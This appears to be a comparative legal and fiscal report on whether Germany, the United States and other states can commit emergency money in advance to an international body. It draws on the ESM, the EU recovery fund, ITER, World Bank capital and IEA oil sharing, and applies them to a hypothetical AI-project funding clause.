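The ESM lends to euro-area states that are losing access to the bond markets, on condition that they carry out agreed reforms. It borrows the money from investors, who charge low interest because the member states back the fund. When it began work in October 2012, its capital was €700 billion. Under the treaty, quoted in Federal Constitutional Court (2014), members pay €80 billion of this in instalments as paid-in capital. The other €620 billion is callable capital, which members have pledged but keep until the fund asks for it. Germany's share was €21.7 billion of the paid-in capital and €168.3 billion of the callable capital.

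Members promise "irrevocably and unconditionally" to contribute their share, and they must meet every capital call on time. The treaty provides for three kinds of call.

| Who issues the call | When | Vote needed | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Governors (the members' finance ministers) | At any time | Unanimity | An appropriate period, up to four months |
| Board of Directors (experts whom the ministers appoint) | When losses have reduced the paid-in capital | Simple majority | An appropriate period, up to four months |
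| Managing Director | When the fund might otherwise miss a payment to its creditors | None | Seven days from receipt |

The Managing Director's call is a fully pre-agreed trigger. The treaty obliges the Managing Director to issue it if the ESM is about to default, and no minister or parliament votes on it. A call would probably require a large borrower to fail, because the ESM's reserves and paid-in capital absorb losses first. The ESM never had to make such a call in its first ten years.

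### Where Germany has a veto

Each member's share of the votes equals its share of the capital. Germany's €190.0248 billion out of €700 billion gave it 27.15% of the votes, leaving 72.85% for the other members.

Granting a loan and setting its conditions normally requires a unanimous vote. If the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that delay would threaten the euro area, an emergency procedure requires only 85% of the votes cast. Many other decisions require 80%. Germany has enough votes to block either kind of majority. At the start, France, with 20.4%, could also block both, while Italy, with 17.9%, could block only the emergency vote. Germany's share has since fallen to just under 27% as more countries have joined the ESM. The Court had foreseen this and held that the government must, if necessary, consent to new members only on the condition that Germany keeps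 its veto.

Because the percentages refer to votes cast, Germany would lose its veto if its representative stayed away. The German statute on the ESM therefore requires the representative to attend, and to vote no unless the Bundestag has approved the decision beforehand. Abstaining also needs approval, since an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision. The full Bundestag must approve each loan and its conditions, and its budget committee must approve any capital call by the Board of Governors.

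This procedure can be fast. On 13 April 2013 the finance ministry asked the Bundestag to approve a loan to Cyprus. The Bundestag approved it on 18 April, and the ESM's governors agreed to the loan on 24 April. However, members of parliament had known the outline of the deal since March.

The veto does not cover the other two kinds of capital call. A simple majority of directors can call in money to replace losses, and the Managing Director can call it in alone to prevent a default. Germany cannot block either call, and the Bundestag does not vote on them. German control is therefore strongest when the ESM decides to lend. If a loan later goes wrong, Germany may have to pay up to its maximum with no further German decision.

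### The test of 2011

The Court developed its test before the ESM existed. In May 2010 the Bundestag authorized guarantees of up to €22.4 billion for loans to Greece. Two weeks later it authorized much larger guarantees for the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), a temporary fund that the ESM later replaced. A group of professors and Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, brought constitutional complaints.

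Any German voter can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament has surrendered control of the budget. Article 38 of the Basic Law guarantees the right to elect the Bundestag, and the Court reasons that this right becomes worthless if the Bundestag has given away the decisions that matter. More than 11,000 people joined one of the later complaints against the European Stability Mechanism. This right to complain makes an advance funding commitment far easier to challenge in Germany than a troop deployment, where the dispute is usually between parliamentary groups and the government.

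In its judgment of 7 September, the Federal Constitutional Court (2011) rejected the complaints but set limits on what the Bundestag may promise. It based them on the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility, its duty to keep control of basic decisions on revenue and spending. As the Court has since restated them, the main limits are these:

- The Bundestag may not accept a mechanism that could impose incalculable costs unless it consents before those costs arise.
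- It may not agree to an automatic payment or guarantee that lacks strict conditions and limited effects, and that escapes its control once started.
- It may not join a permanent treaty mechanism that amounts to liability for what other states freely decide.
- It must approve each large aid measure individually and keep enough influence over how the money is spent.

The 2010 guarantees were upheld, as the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) later summarised, because their total was limited, the Bundestag approved each large measure and could monitor the conditions, and the aid had an end date. The EFSF statute had only required the government to try to reach agreement with the budget committee before giving a guarantee, but the Court interpreted this as a duty to obtain the committee's consent. *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts* (Breidthardt, 2011) reported that this might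 make it harder for Europe to deliver aid quickly.

The judges were much less strict about the amount. According to a Bundestag analysis of the ruling, they set no numerical ceiling for guarantees. The Court has said only that a commitment might be too large if it suspended the Bundestag's control of the budget for a considerable time. It leaves the legislature wide discretion to judge how likely a payment is and what the country can afford. A promise of €190 billion, about three fifths of the 2012 federal budget, could therefore be lawful, while a promise with no upper limit might not be, even if it involved less money.

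The test is also unusually hard to change because the Court derives it from the principle of democracy, which Article 79(3) of the Basic Law protects even against constitutional amendment. Parliament could, with enough votes, amend the rule that the Bundestag must approve deployments, but no majority could validate a treaty that handed over the core of the budget power.

### Fixing the ceiling at €190 billion

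The Bundestag approved the ESM treaty by a two-thirds majority in June 2012, and opponents asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the president from ratifying it. On 12 September the Court refused, but it required the government to settle two doubts about the treaty before ratification. *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, calls the ruling a "conditional yes" and says legal observers had widely predicted it.

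The more important doubt was whether €190.0248 billion was the most that Germany could owe. Article 8(5) of the treaty limits each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its share of the capital. But under Article 25(2), if one member fails to meet a call, the fund makes an increased call on all members to cover the gap. Someone could argue that Germany would then have to pay more than its share, because the fund would later repay the excess. The judges thought this reading unlikely, but they would not let Germany take the risk, because the Basic Law requires a clear and final limit.

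The Court also wanted certainty that the treaty's secrecy rules, which protect the ESM's documents and require confidentiality from its staff, would not keep information from the Bundestag.

On 27 September all the member states settled both points in a joint declaration. They declared that no provision of the treaty can lead to payments above a member's share without the agreement of its representative and due regard to national procedures, and they called this an essential basis of their consent to the treaty. Austria's Constitutional Court relied on the declaration when it upheld the treaty in 2013. This is a simple solution for anyone drafting a funding trigger, since the members clarified the limit without amending the treaty.

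Even with a fixed ceiling, the objection remained that Germany has no veto over two kinds of call. The Court replied that the Bundestag controls the causes of those calls. It approves the total commitment and then each loan, including its size, length and conditions, so it has a say in how likely later losses are. This argument is weaker for losses from the fund's own borrowing and investment, because the Bundestag can influence only the general guidelines for those activities. The judges accepted the government's forecast that such losses were unlikely.

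### A duty to be able to pay

In its final judgment on the ESM, in March 2014, the Court rejected the remaining complaints and examined more closely a duty it had imposed on the Bundestag in September 2012. A member that misses a payment to the ESM loses all its votes until it has paid, and the voting thresholds then apply to the remaining votes. If Germany fell behind, the other members could grant loans, set their conditions and call in more capital without it. The Bundestag would lose its influence as well, because it acts within the ESM only through the German representative's vote.

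The Federal Constitutional Court held that, to prevent this, the legislature must arrange the budget so that Germany can meet every call in full and on time. This applies even to calls Germany considers unjustified. It can pay them under reservation and take the dispute to the ESM's governors and then to the Court of Justice of the European Union. If it refused to pay, it would probably have no vote while the case went on.

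A doctrine meant to protect parliament's control of spending thus obliges parliament to keep money available. This is consistent, because the Bundestag agreed to pay when it approved the treaty and would lose more control than it gained by refusing later. But a parliament that approves a funding trigger with a similar penalty gives up, in practice, any chance to refuse.

The judges then asked whether Germany could produce the money in seven days under its budget law. The Basic Law lets the finance minister authorize spending outside the budget, but only for a need that is unforeseen and unavoidable. An ESM call hardly qualifies, since its legal basis and maximum amount are already known. The alternative is a supplementary budget, which needs a statute, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, may take three weeks to comment on the bill. Both chambers could finish within a week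 if everyone cooperated and waived the usual deadlines, but the Court would not assume this.

The Bundestag must therefore include foreseeable calls in the regular budget, using an honest forecast of their probability, timing and size. The judges thought such a forecast was possible because a member's debt level and bond repayment dates show how close it is to financial trouble.

At the time, the budgets included the instalments of paid-in capital but nothing for the €168.3 billion of callable capital. The Court accepted this because the legislature expected no calls. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because a sudden call is one that the forecast missed, and Germany would then depend on the two procedures that the judges had just found unreliable. In practice, the ruling probably obliges the Bundestag to review its forecast whenever a borrower gets into difficulty. That may be enough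 for a debt crisis, which usually builds up over months.

### Nine members deciding for 620

If the full Bundestag is too slow, a smaller body might approve payments in its place. The Bundestag tried this in October 2011, when it raised the German guarantees for the EFSF to about €211 billion. For particularly urgent or confidential decisions, the new law gave the Bundestag's powers to nine of the budget committee's 41 members. They were to act on behalf of a legislature of 620, according to DW's *Debt crisis and democracy* (2012).

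Two Social Democratic members of the Bundestag sued the day after it elected the nine members, and the Court suspended the arrangement within hours. In its final ruling on 28 February, the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that the Bundestag may exclude members from such decisions only to protect another interest with constitutional status, and only in strict proportion to that interest. Parliament's ability to function is such an interest, so urgency and secrecy can both, in principle, justify excluding members.

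The ruling's treatment of urgency matters most for a funding trigger. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Application in Organstreit proceedings regarding the Bundestag's right of participation/EFSF successful* (2012), explains why the judges rejected urgency as a reason to leave decisions to a nine-member committee. (*Organstreit* proceedings are disputes between constitutional bodies or their members.) Nobody had shown why the committee had to be as small as possible. Nine people are a little easier to convene than a whole parliament, but that did not justify excluding everyone else. The nine had no deputies, so a few absences could have left them unable to decide. Every EFSF measure also needed long preparation by the fund and the state requesting help.

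The need for secrecy justified letting the committee decide on one kind of measure, the EFSF's purchases of a state's bonds from investors to support their price. Such a purchase would probably fail if the plan became known beforehand. The committee could make these decisions provided that its membership reflected the strength of the parties in the Bundestag. The later ESM statute has a special committee only for such purchases.

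The ruling does not rule out a fast procedure that is properly justified. If a treaty gave members two days to approve a payment, and the Bundestag could show that a full session was impossible in that time, the urgency argument would be stronger than it was in 2012. The whole budget committee would be a safer choice than nine members, because the 2014 judgment confirms that majority decisions by that committee can satisfy the minimum requirements of democracy. Individual members of the Bundestag could still sue over their exclusion.

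### Estonia, which has no veto

The German judges could rely on Germany's veto, but most ESM members don't have one. Estonia's share was €1.3 billion and it had 0.19% of the votes, so other members could outvote it under the emergency procedure. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews laws, asked the Supreme Court to declare that procedure unconstitutional. He argued that other states could decide to lend money for which Estonia was liable, and that the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, would have no say.

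On 12 July 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against him by ten votes to nine. The majority agreed that the procedure limits the parliament's power over the budget and the country's financial sovereignty, but held that a good enough reason could justify this. Estonia uses the euro, and a collapse of the currency area would damage its economy and therefore the state's ability to protect people's rights. If every member kept a veto, one small state could block a rescue that all the others thought essential, so the majority saw no less restrictive method that would work as well.

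The two courts agreed on much of how the treaty works. The Federal Constitutional Court cited the Estonian ruling for the view that members can forecast future calls and have no duty to agree to a capital increase. The courts differed on parliament's role. The German court required that the link between the Bundestag and the ESM's decisions never be broken, while the Estonian majority allowed parliament to lose its say in an emergency if the danger was serious and the maximum payment was known.

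The Estonian reasoning is more useful to a large international project, because only a few members of any such body can have a veto. But barely half of the judges accepted it, even though the country's liability had a clear limit. A treaty without such a limit would have been much harder to defend in Estonia too.

### The EU recovery fund

In 2020 the European Union agreed to borrow up to €750 billion, in 2018 prices, to help its members recover from the pandemic, with €390 billion for grants and the rest for loans. The EU must repay the debt by the end of 2058, mostly from its members' contributions. If the EU runs short of cash, the Commission can call on the member states for extra money. If one state does not pay, the Commission can provisionally ask the others to cover the gap, within an annual limit that depends on the size of each country's economy.

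A group around the economist Bernd Lucke challenged the German statute that approved the plan. The Court rejected the challenge on 6 December 2022. It doubted whether EU law allowed borrowing on this scale, but found no obvious breach. It also found that the plan left the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility intact, because the amount, purpose and period of the borrowing were limited. Germany might have to cover for other states, but the judges did not regard this as a permanent liability for those states' decisions. The government and the Bundestag must, however, keep watching how the EU spends the money and how the risks develop. The only dissenter, Judge Peter Müller, accused the majority of abandoning effective review and feared that the plan would become a model for permanent common debt.

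This ruling goes further than those on the ESM in one respect. The Bundestag approves every ESM loan, and Germany can block it. The EU Council approved the national spending plans under the recovery fund by qualified majority, so Germany had no veto over them. The Court therefore accepts that a single vote at the start can be enough, at least if the total, the purpose and the end date are fixed and the occasion is exceptional.

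Finland, which has no constitutional court, reviewed the same recovery plan through parliament's Constitutional Law Committee. The committee's members are members of parliament, who hear legal scholars and decide before the vote whether a bill fits the constitution. Parliament treats the committee's opinions as binding. The main question is often how large a majority a bill needs. In April 2021 the committee concluded that the plan affected Finland's sovereignty and parliament's budget power so much that it needed two thirds of the votes cast. Parliament approved it the following month by 134 votes to 57, just above that threshold.

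The Finnish method gives an answer before the country is bound, so other states do not begin relying on a promise and then wait years for a court ruling. The committee's objections can also lead to changes in a treaty while governments are still negotiating it. In late 2011 the committee objected to the draft of the ESM's emergency voting procedure, and Finland's government pressed for changes before parliament approved the treaty by a simple majority in June 2012. The disadvantage is that politicians decide, and a government with a large enough majority can pass a commitment that German judges would forbid altogether.

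### Clause B under German law

Under Clause B of the hypothetical AI treaty, Germany owes 25% of any call that the project's council makes after a certification, or €1 billion if the council calls the full €4 billion. If votes in the council follow the same shares, the other members hold 75%. They can outvote Germany if a call needs 70% of the votes, but not if it needs 80%. The United States, with 40%, can block a call in either case.

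| | 70% needed: Germany can be outvoted | 80% needed: Germany has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| **Calls limited to €4 billion** | Probably lawful, if the limit covers all calls together | Lawful |
| **No limit** | Almost certainly unlawful | Probably lawful, but each call depends on the Bundestag |

The version with no limit and a 70% threshold combines the features the Court has ruled out since 2011. Other states could impose costs that nobody can calculate, and the Bundestag could not stop them. Requiring a certified danger would strictly limit when a call could start, but it would not limit how much the council could then demand.

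An 80% threshold solves this, because the Bundestag could pass a statute like the one on the ESM and require the German representative to vote no unless it had approved. Germany would then owe only what the Bundestag had accepted. But the other members would again have to wait for a parliamentary vote in Berlin. The protection would also depend on Germany keeping its voting rights. If the treaty suspended the voting rights of members who paid late, as the ESM treaty does, one late payment could expose Germany to unlimited calls.

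The hard case is the limited call that Germany cannot block. An opponent would point out that the Court allowed ESM calls without a veto only because the Bundestag had approved the loans behind them. Under Clause B, the Bundestag has no such earlier vote, because it does not decide which models the project trains or how it tests them. On this view, Germany would be liable for other states' decisions.

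A German court would probably accept the clause, partly because the sum is small. The Court has said that the larger the sum, the stronger the Bundestag's rights must be, and €1 billion is about 0.2% of a federal budget of more than €500 billion. Under the recovery fund ruling, one approval at the start can also be enough for a limited commitment with a defined purpose. However, no ruling has dealt with a trigger quite like this one.

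The current draft would need changes. "Up to €4 billion" could mean €4 billion for each certification, and the panel might certify several dangers in a year. After five full calls Germany would have paid €5 billion, and nothing in the text would prevent a sixth. Clause B also does not say what happens if another member fails to pay. If the United States defaulted and the other members had to cover its 40% in proportion to their own shares, Germany would owe 25/60 of €4 billion, or about €1.67 billion. Both gaps resemble the one that the German judges made the ESM members close in 2012, and a single sentence could close them by saying that no member ever owes more than a stated total, whatever the number of calls and whoever defaults. The treaty should also list what the project may spend the money on, because the Bundestag must have some influence over its use.

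The seven-day deadline is then a matter of budget law. The finance minister could not easily use the emergency spending power for a payment that a treaty describes in advance, and a supplementary budget might take weeks. Forecasting is also harder than for the ESM, because no debt ratio or repayment date gives warning that a model is about to escape. The Bundestag could set aside €1 billion in every annual budget, which is realistic for a sum this size. Alternatively, the members could pay the €4 billion into a reserve when the project begins. The council's vote would then release money the project already held, so no German authority would have to find or approve a payment during the emergency.

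## Can the United States promise money before Congress appropriates it?

The United States can promise money in a treaty, but no official may pay it until Congress has passed an appropriation. Congress can appropriate the money years before any emergency and without an end date, and the Treasury could then meet an international call for funds within days. More often, Congress has approved the promise without appropriating the money.

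### Why a treaty cannot release money

The Appropriations Clause in Article I of the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Such a law has to pass both chambers, whereas the president can make a treaty with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. If a treaty could release money by itself, the president and the Senate could spend without the approval of the House of Representatives.

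In 1796 the House debated for weeks whether it had to fund the Jay Treaty, which settled several disputes with Britain. The Senate had already approved the treaty. House members declared that they were free to refuse the money, then voted 51 to 48 to provide it.

Judges have taken the same view. FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution* quotes an early Supreme Court opinion that, when a treaty is not self-executing, "the legislature must execute the contract". A federal circuit court in Michigan addressed money more specifically in *Turner v. American Baptist Missionary Union* (1852). A treaty with Indian tribes had promised a missionary society the proceeds from the sale of 160 acres. The court wrote that the treaty-making power cannot appropriate money, that members of Congress use their own judgement in granting or withholding it, and that every foreign government may be presumed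 to know this. The lawsuit was mainly about who could claim the land, so the passage carries limited weight as precedent. A foreign government's knowledge of the rule also does not cancel the debt under international law.

Relying on an official's word does not entitle anyone to money Congress has not appropriated either. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused disability payments to a former Navy welder who had lost them by following a government employee's wrong advice, because no appropriation covered the payment.

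Congress enforces the Appropriations Clause through the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has made available. It also bars them from committing money before Congress appropriates it, unless a law authorizes them to. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, though no official is known to have been convicted. A separate statute limits each appropriation to the purposes Congress named, so the Treasury could not use the Energy Department's research budget, for example, to pay the AI project's request for funds.

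Congress can also authorize a commitment without funding it. Stiff (2020) explains in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* that "contract authority" lets an agency bind the government but not pay, and that a law that only authorizes a future appropriation provides no money.

The government can legally owe money that Congress has not appropriated. In a 2020 case that Stiff cites, the Supreme Court held that the government owed health insurers about $12 billion under a statutory formula, although Congress had not appropriated the money. The insurers could sue and collect from a permanent fund for court judgments. The AI project could not do the same, because the court that hears such claims has no jurisdiction over claims that depend on a treaty unless Congress provides otherwise. Even if Congress did, a lawsuit would take far longer than the seven days in Clause B.

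### The space station clause

Like the North Atlantic Treaty, the International Space Station agreement defers to its members' own procedures, in this case for funding. *Article 15 Funding*, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, makes each partner's financial obligations subject to its funding procedures and "the availability of appropriated funds". The partners promise their best efforts to obtain the money, and must notify and consult each other if funding problems threaten a contribution.

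With these words in Clause B, a full call would oblige the president to ask Congress for €1.6 billion, but not to pay it. If the president made a serious effort and Congress still refused, the United States would have broken no promise. The project would receive €2.4 billion instead of €4 billion, and the other members would have no claim to the missing €1.6 billion. They would probably demand the same exception, and the funding trigger would then guarantee only consultation.

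The arrangement suits the space station better than an emergency fund, which depends on receiving cash. Each station partner bears the costs of its own responsibilities, and under the agreement the partners are to minimize exchanges of funds, through barter if necessary.

### How Congress cut the money for ITER

The United States agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, with the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The US commitment was $1.1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*. The agreement took effect in October 2007, but two months later Congress appropriated nothing for that year's US contribution.

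President George W. Bush had requested $160 million for ITER for fiscal year 2008. AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008) quotes the language accompanying the spending law, which provided $0 for the US contribution and $10.724 million for related research and development. That language also barred the Energy Department from making up the shortfall with money from other fusion programmes. AIP noted that the administration had told Congress in its budget request that the United States would be a "full partner" in the project.

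Congress cut funding for ITER, a two-month-old international commitment, but gave the domestic fusion programme more than Bush had requested. *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding* (2007), from the fusion newsletter FPN, puts the domestic figure at $278.5 million before a small general reduction, about $10 million above the request.

The funding cuts affected US deliveries immediately. In January 2008, Raymond Orbach of the Energy Department wrote to ITER's director general that the United States would defer its cash contribution, postpone some design and research work, and not start buying the components with the longest delivery times. FPN's *USDOE Reacts to ITER Funding Cuts* (2008) reprints the letter. The US project office stayed open, and American staff continued to work at ITER. Orbach wrote that the United States remained "firmly committed" to its obligations, but he had no authority to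 find the money elsewhere.

Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, called the omission an embarrassing mistake and warned that failing to pay $160 million might expose the country to a default charge of $750 million. If he was right about the charge, even a penalty more than four times the payment had not deterred Congress. FPN's *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (February 2009) reported that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on $124 million for that fiscal year, after the US team had struggled for two years to keep minimal staffing. A reactor that takes decades to build can survive a delay that an emergency call cannot.

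### Appropriating before the call

Many appropriations are available for new commitments only until the fiscal year ends on 30 September. A no-year appropriation instead remains available until it is spent. The government can then answer a call without another vote, but the sum is fixed, so Congress must vote again once it runs out. A permanent appropriation can cover each future call as it arises, with or without a maximum, and stays in force until Congress changes the law.

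The Supreme Court showed how little the Constitution requires of such laws in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd.* (2024). The bureau, which regulates consumer lending, is funded from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap that rises with inflation, and Congress doesn't vote on the funding each year. Associations of payday lenders argued that both chambers must periodically approve an agency's funding, so that either chamber can stop the money by not acting.

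The Court rejected this argument by 7 votes to 2. It held that an appropriation needs only to identify a source of public money and a purpose. The Constitution sets a time limit only for money to support armies, at two years. The first Congress let the customs service and the post office fund themselves indefinitely from what they collected, and it often granted "sums not exceeding" an amount while leaving the spending to the executive.

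A standing appropriation for Clause B could easily meet this test. It would name the Treasury as the source and the project's emergency costs as the purpose, and it would set a maximum payment. Its weak point is that the project's council, rather than a US official like the bureau's director, would decide the size of each call. An opponent could therefore add a nondelegation claim, though a fixed purpose and maximum would leave the council little power over US law.

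### Callable capital at the World Bank

The United States has made both funded and unfunded promises to the World Bank. The bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), has callable capital like the ESM's. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* puts the US share of this capital at $52 billion.

Before 1981, Congress appropriated callable capital in full when it approved a subscription. Since then it has usually passed a "program limitation", which lets the United States subscribe to the shares but supplies no money to meet a call. In a survey the World Bank published in April 2024, the US government reported that $7.66 billion of its callable capital at the IBRD, about 15%, had been appropriated. The Treasury could pay that sum without another vote in Congress. The White House budget office can release the money within a day or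 two, and payment can follow within a few days if officials have prepared for it.

For the other 85%, Congress would have to vote after the call, or when it became foreseeable. The administration could send Congress an emergency request within days, but it told the bank that the time Congress would need "is not predictable". Congress still follows this practice. A recent addition to the U.S. Code, *22 U.S.C. § 290i–13*, authorizes $7.8 billion for callable shares in the African Development Bank, but only as far as appropriations acts allow the subscription.

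The US government maintains that the full faith and credit of the United States backs all this capital, as it does Treasury bonds, even where Congress has not yet appropriated the money. *The legal underpinnings of MDB callable capital* (Humphrey, 2024) describes how a 1946 opinion by the US Attorney General, confirming that the country was liable for its share, helped persuade investors to lend to the new bank. Refusing a call would be very damaging, since it might make investors doubt other US debts. But no major development bank has ever called its capital, so the assurance is untested, and it does not itself authorize the Treasury to pay.

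Congress has also funded some subscriptions through borrowing. Under the U.S. Code's *Payment of subscriptions to Fund and Bank by United States*, the Treasury may use $8.675 billion from selling government securities to pay what the country owes on certain subscriptions to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It can also give the two institutions interest-free notes, payable on demand, in exchange for dollars. The Treasury needs no further vote from Congress within those limits.

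### The credit line to the IMF

Congress has been willing to fund a much larger call in advance, through the US credit line to the IMF. Under the New Arrangements to Borrow, about 40 countries and institutions have agreed to lend to the Fund if its ordinary resources run short. In 2009 Congress appropriated the dollar equivalent of up to 75 billion of the Fund's accounting units for such loans, then worth more than $100 billion, and made the money available until spent. The Treasury can therefore lend up to the approved limit without a further vote, but Congress must approve any increase in that limit.

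The credit line is easier for Congress to accept than Clause B because the Fund repays what it borrows, while the AI project would spend the money. Activating the credit line requires an 85% majority, and the United States has had enough votes to block it. It could similarly block a call under Clause B if votes were weighted by contribution.

### Paying into escrow

Congress could also pay the U.S. share into an escrow account before any emergency, and an independent trustee would release the money on agreed conditions. A call for the money would then need no further vote, as with the reserve suggested for Germany. Congress would have to permit this expressly, because federal law generally forbids paying public money in advance.

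In December 2024, a few weeks before President Trump returned to office, the Treasury moved $20 billion in loan money for Ukraine out of its own accounts and into a World Bank fund. Money held at an American bank is less protected. The Environmental Protection Agency had placed $20 billion for climate projects at Citibank in 2024, but under new leadership it cancelled the grants in 2025 while the accounts were frozen. A divided appeals panel sided with the agency that September, and the full court later agreed to rehear the case. The choice of trustee and the terms on which the government can take the money back therefore matter as much as paying early.

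### A president who withholds the money

Even after Congress appropriates the money, a president might refuse to spend it, which is called impoundment. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Richard Nixon withheld large sums. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress for a rescission, a law that takes the money back. The president may withhold the money for up to 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree. So even a lawful request could make the United States miss the deadline in Clause B.

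Trump tested these limits in 2025 with foreign aid, which is probably the part of the budget most like a payment to an international project. He paused much of it on his first day back in office. In March the Supreme Court, by 5 votes to 4, left in place an order to pay about $2 billion for work that aid organisations and contractors had already completed. In July, at Trump's request, Congress passed a bill rescinding about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid. The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so Congress could cancel a reserve for AI emergencies in the same way.

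In late August Trump asked Congress to cancel a further $4.9 billion. Fewer than 45 days remained in the fiscal year, so the money could expire before the period for considering the request ended. Critics call this a pocket rescission, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, considers it illegal. But Stiff points out that the executive branch does not regard the office's opinions as binding.

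A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended the order as it applied to about $4 billion, over the dissent of three justices. In this preliminary ruling, the majority thought the government had sufficiently shown that the 1974 Act prevents private groups from suing to enforce the appropriations. It also gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful, but the money was due to expire four days later.

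Domestic recipients have sometimes had more success. In February 2026, after New York and New Jersey sued, a federal judge in New York issued a temporary order requiring the administration to release frozen payments for a rail tunnel under the Hudson River. An international AI project would resemble the aid organisations more than the two states, because payments to it are part of foreign policy.

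Congress could reduce the risk by writing that the Treasury "shall pay" a valid call within seven days. Stiff finds support in Supreme Court cases for the view that officials must commit funds when Congress has required it. A no-year appropriation would also prevent a president from waiting for the money to expire. Neither measure ensures that a court would order payment in time.

### The US share of Clause B

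For a full call on the United States under Clause B, the main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Further vote after the call? | Could it pay within seven days? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty promise, with or without the space station wording | Yes | Only if Congress acts within days |
| Program limitation or contract authority | Yes | Only if Congress acts within days |
| No-year appropriation | No, until the money runs out | Yes, if the Treasury has prepared |
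| Permanent appropriation or borrowing authority | No, up to any limit in the law | Yes, if the Treasury has prepared |
| Escrow | No | Yes, if the trustee can release the money at once |

Congress can act within a week after a great shock. It passed a $40 billion emergency appropriation three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed it on 18 September. A technical panel's certification that a model might help someone build a weapon is unlikely to unite Congress in the same way, especially if nobody has yet been hurt.

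A no-year appropriation of €1.6 billion would cover one full call, and a second call would need a new vote. A permanent appropriation could cover several calls, up to a stated total. The law should express its maximum as the dollar equivalent of a sum in euros, as Congress did with the IMF's accounting units. The US share would be $1.76 billion at $1.10 to the euro and $1.92 billion at $1.20, so an appropriation fixed at $1.76 billion would leave $160 million unpaid at the higher rate.

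Funding the trigger in advance might also take up more of the budget than callable capital did. According to the US answer to the World Bank, past appropriations for callable capital did not count as expected spending because a call was so unlikely. Budget officials might not consider AI emergencies as unlikely. Escrow would require the whole payment at the start, even if no emergency followed, but it is the only arrangement in the table that does not depend on the president's cooperation when the call comes.

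## How have standing laws tied to international decisions worked?

Standing laws tied to international decisions have worked fairly well where a national official still issued the final order and the government had a say in the international decision. Arrangements meant to run automatically have done worse. Oil-importing states agreed in 1974 to share oil after a 7% loss of supply, but there is no sign that they have ever done so. Britain automatically froze the assets of anyone listed by a UN committee until its Supreme Court quashed the rule in 2010.

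| International decision | Standing national law | Who must still act | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of a 7% oil supply loss | US Energy Policy and Conservation Act | The president, after notifying Congress | No known activation |
| Agreement to release oil stocks | Each member's law on emergency stocks | Each government | Six releases since 1991 |
| UN Security Council sanctions | US UN Participation Act, section 5; UK United Nations Act 1946 | The president; British ministers | Frequent |
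| NATO or EU decision to deploy forces | Hungary's constitution | The Hungarian government | Regular since 2003 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) declares a health emergency | Each state's public health law | National health authorities | Eight emergencies from 2009 to 2024 |

### The 7% oil trigger

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, sixteen importing countries, including the United States and West Germany, founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its founding treaty, the 1974 Agreement on an International Energy Program, contains a trigger agreed in advance. The current text, in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, obliges members to hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of net imports and to keep a plan ready for cutting consumption. If the group loses oil equal to 7% of its consumption, every member must cut consumption by 7% and the members must share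 what is left. At 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. If only one member is short, it absorbs the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest.

The IEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, decides whether supply has fallen that far or soon will. A committee of members then has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member government sits, then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. The emergency measures take effect unless a special majority on the Board votes to stop, limit or delay them, so no single government can block them. Members must carry out the measures within 15 days, which is at most 23 days after the Secretariat's finding.

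The United States put its treaty obligations into law in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Section 251, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 42*, lets the president issue a rule requiring companies that produce, ship, refine or store oil to send it to other members at prices he sets. Congress doesn't vote on the rule, but the president must first send it to Congress with a finding that US obligations under the treaty require it. The members' sharing system must already be active, and the rule lapses 12 months after Congress receives it.

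Congress protected itself in other ways. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President to Respond to a Severe Energy* (1982), a memorandum that Congress had requested, the Act refers to the treaty as the United States signed it in 1974, so the treaty's members could not widen the president's powers by changing its substance later. Another section denies that Congress approved the treaty's specific terms, even though the Act gives the president power to perform an international obligation under it.

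The domestic powers needed for this arrangement have also weakened. The Justice Department named two statutes that could be used to make the required cuts in consumption, but Congress repealed the relevant part of one of them in 2000, according to GovInfo. A treaty obligation can remain in force for decades while the domestic powers needed to carry it out disappear, and nobody may notice if the obligation is never triggered.

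Other members of the International Energy Agency also left the last step to a national authority. Under New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, the governor-general may declare a petroleum emergency if the country's obligations appear to require emergency measures. The agency's finding is a ground for the declaration but does not replace it.

### Why members release stocks instead

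Paterson and Fleming (2021), in *The International Energy Agency*, write that a 7% disruption in oil supply had not yet occurred. Sweden asked for help under the sharing system during the 1979 oil crisis, after the Iranian revolution, but the Secretariat did not make the finding Sweden wanted. Soaring prices from 1979 to 1981 still badly hurt members whose losses stayed below 7%.

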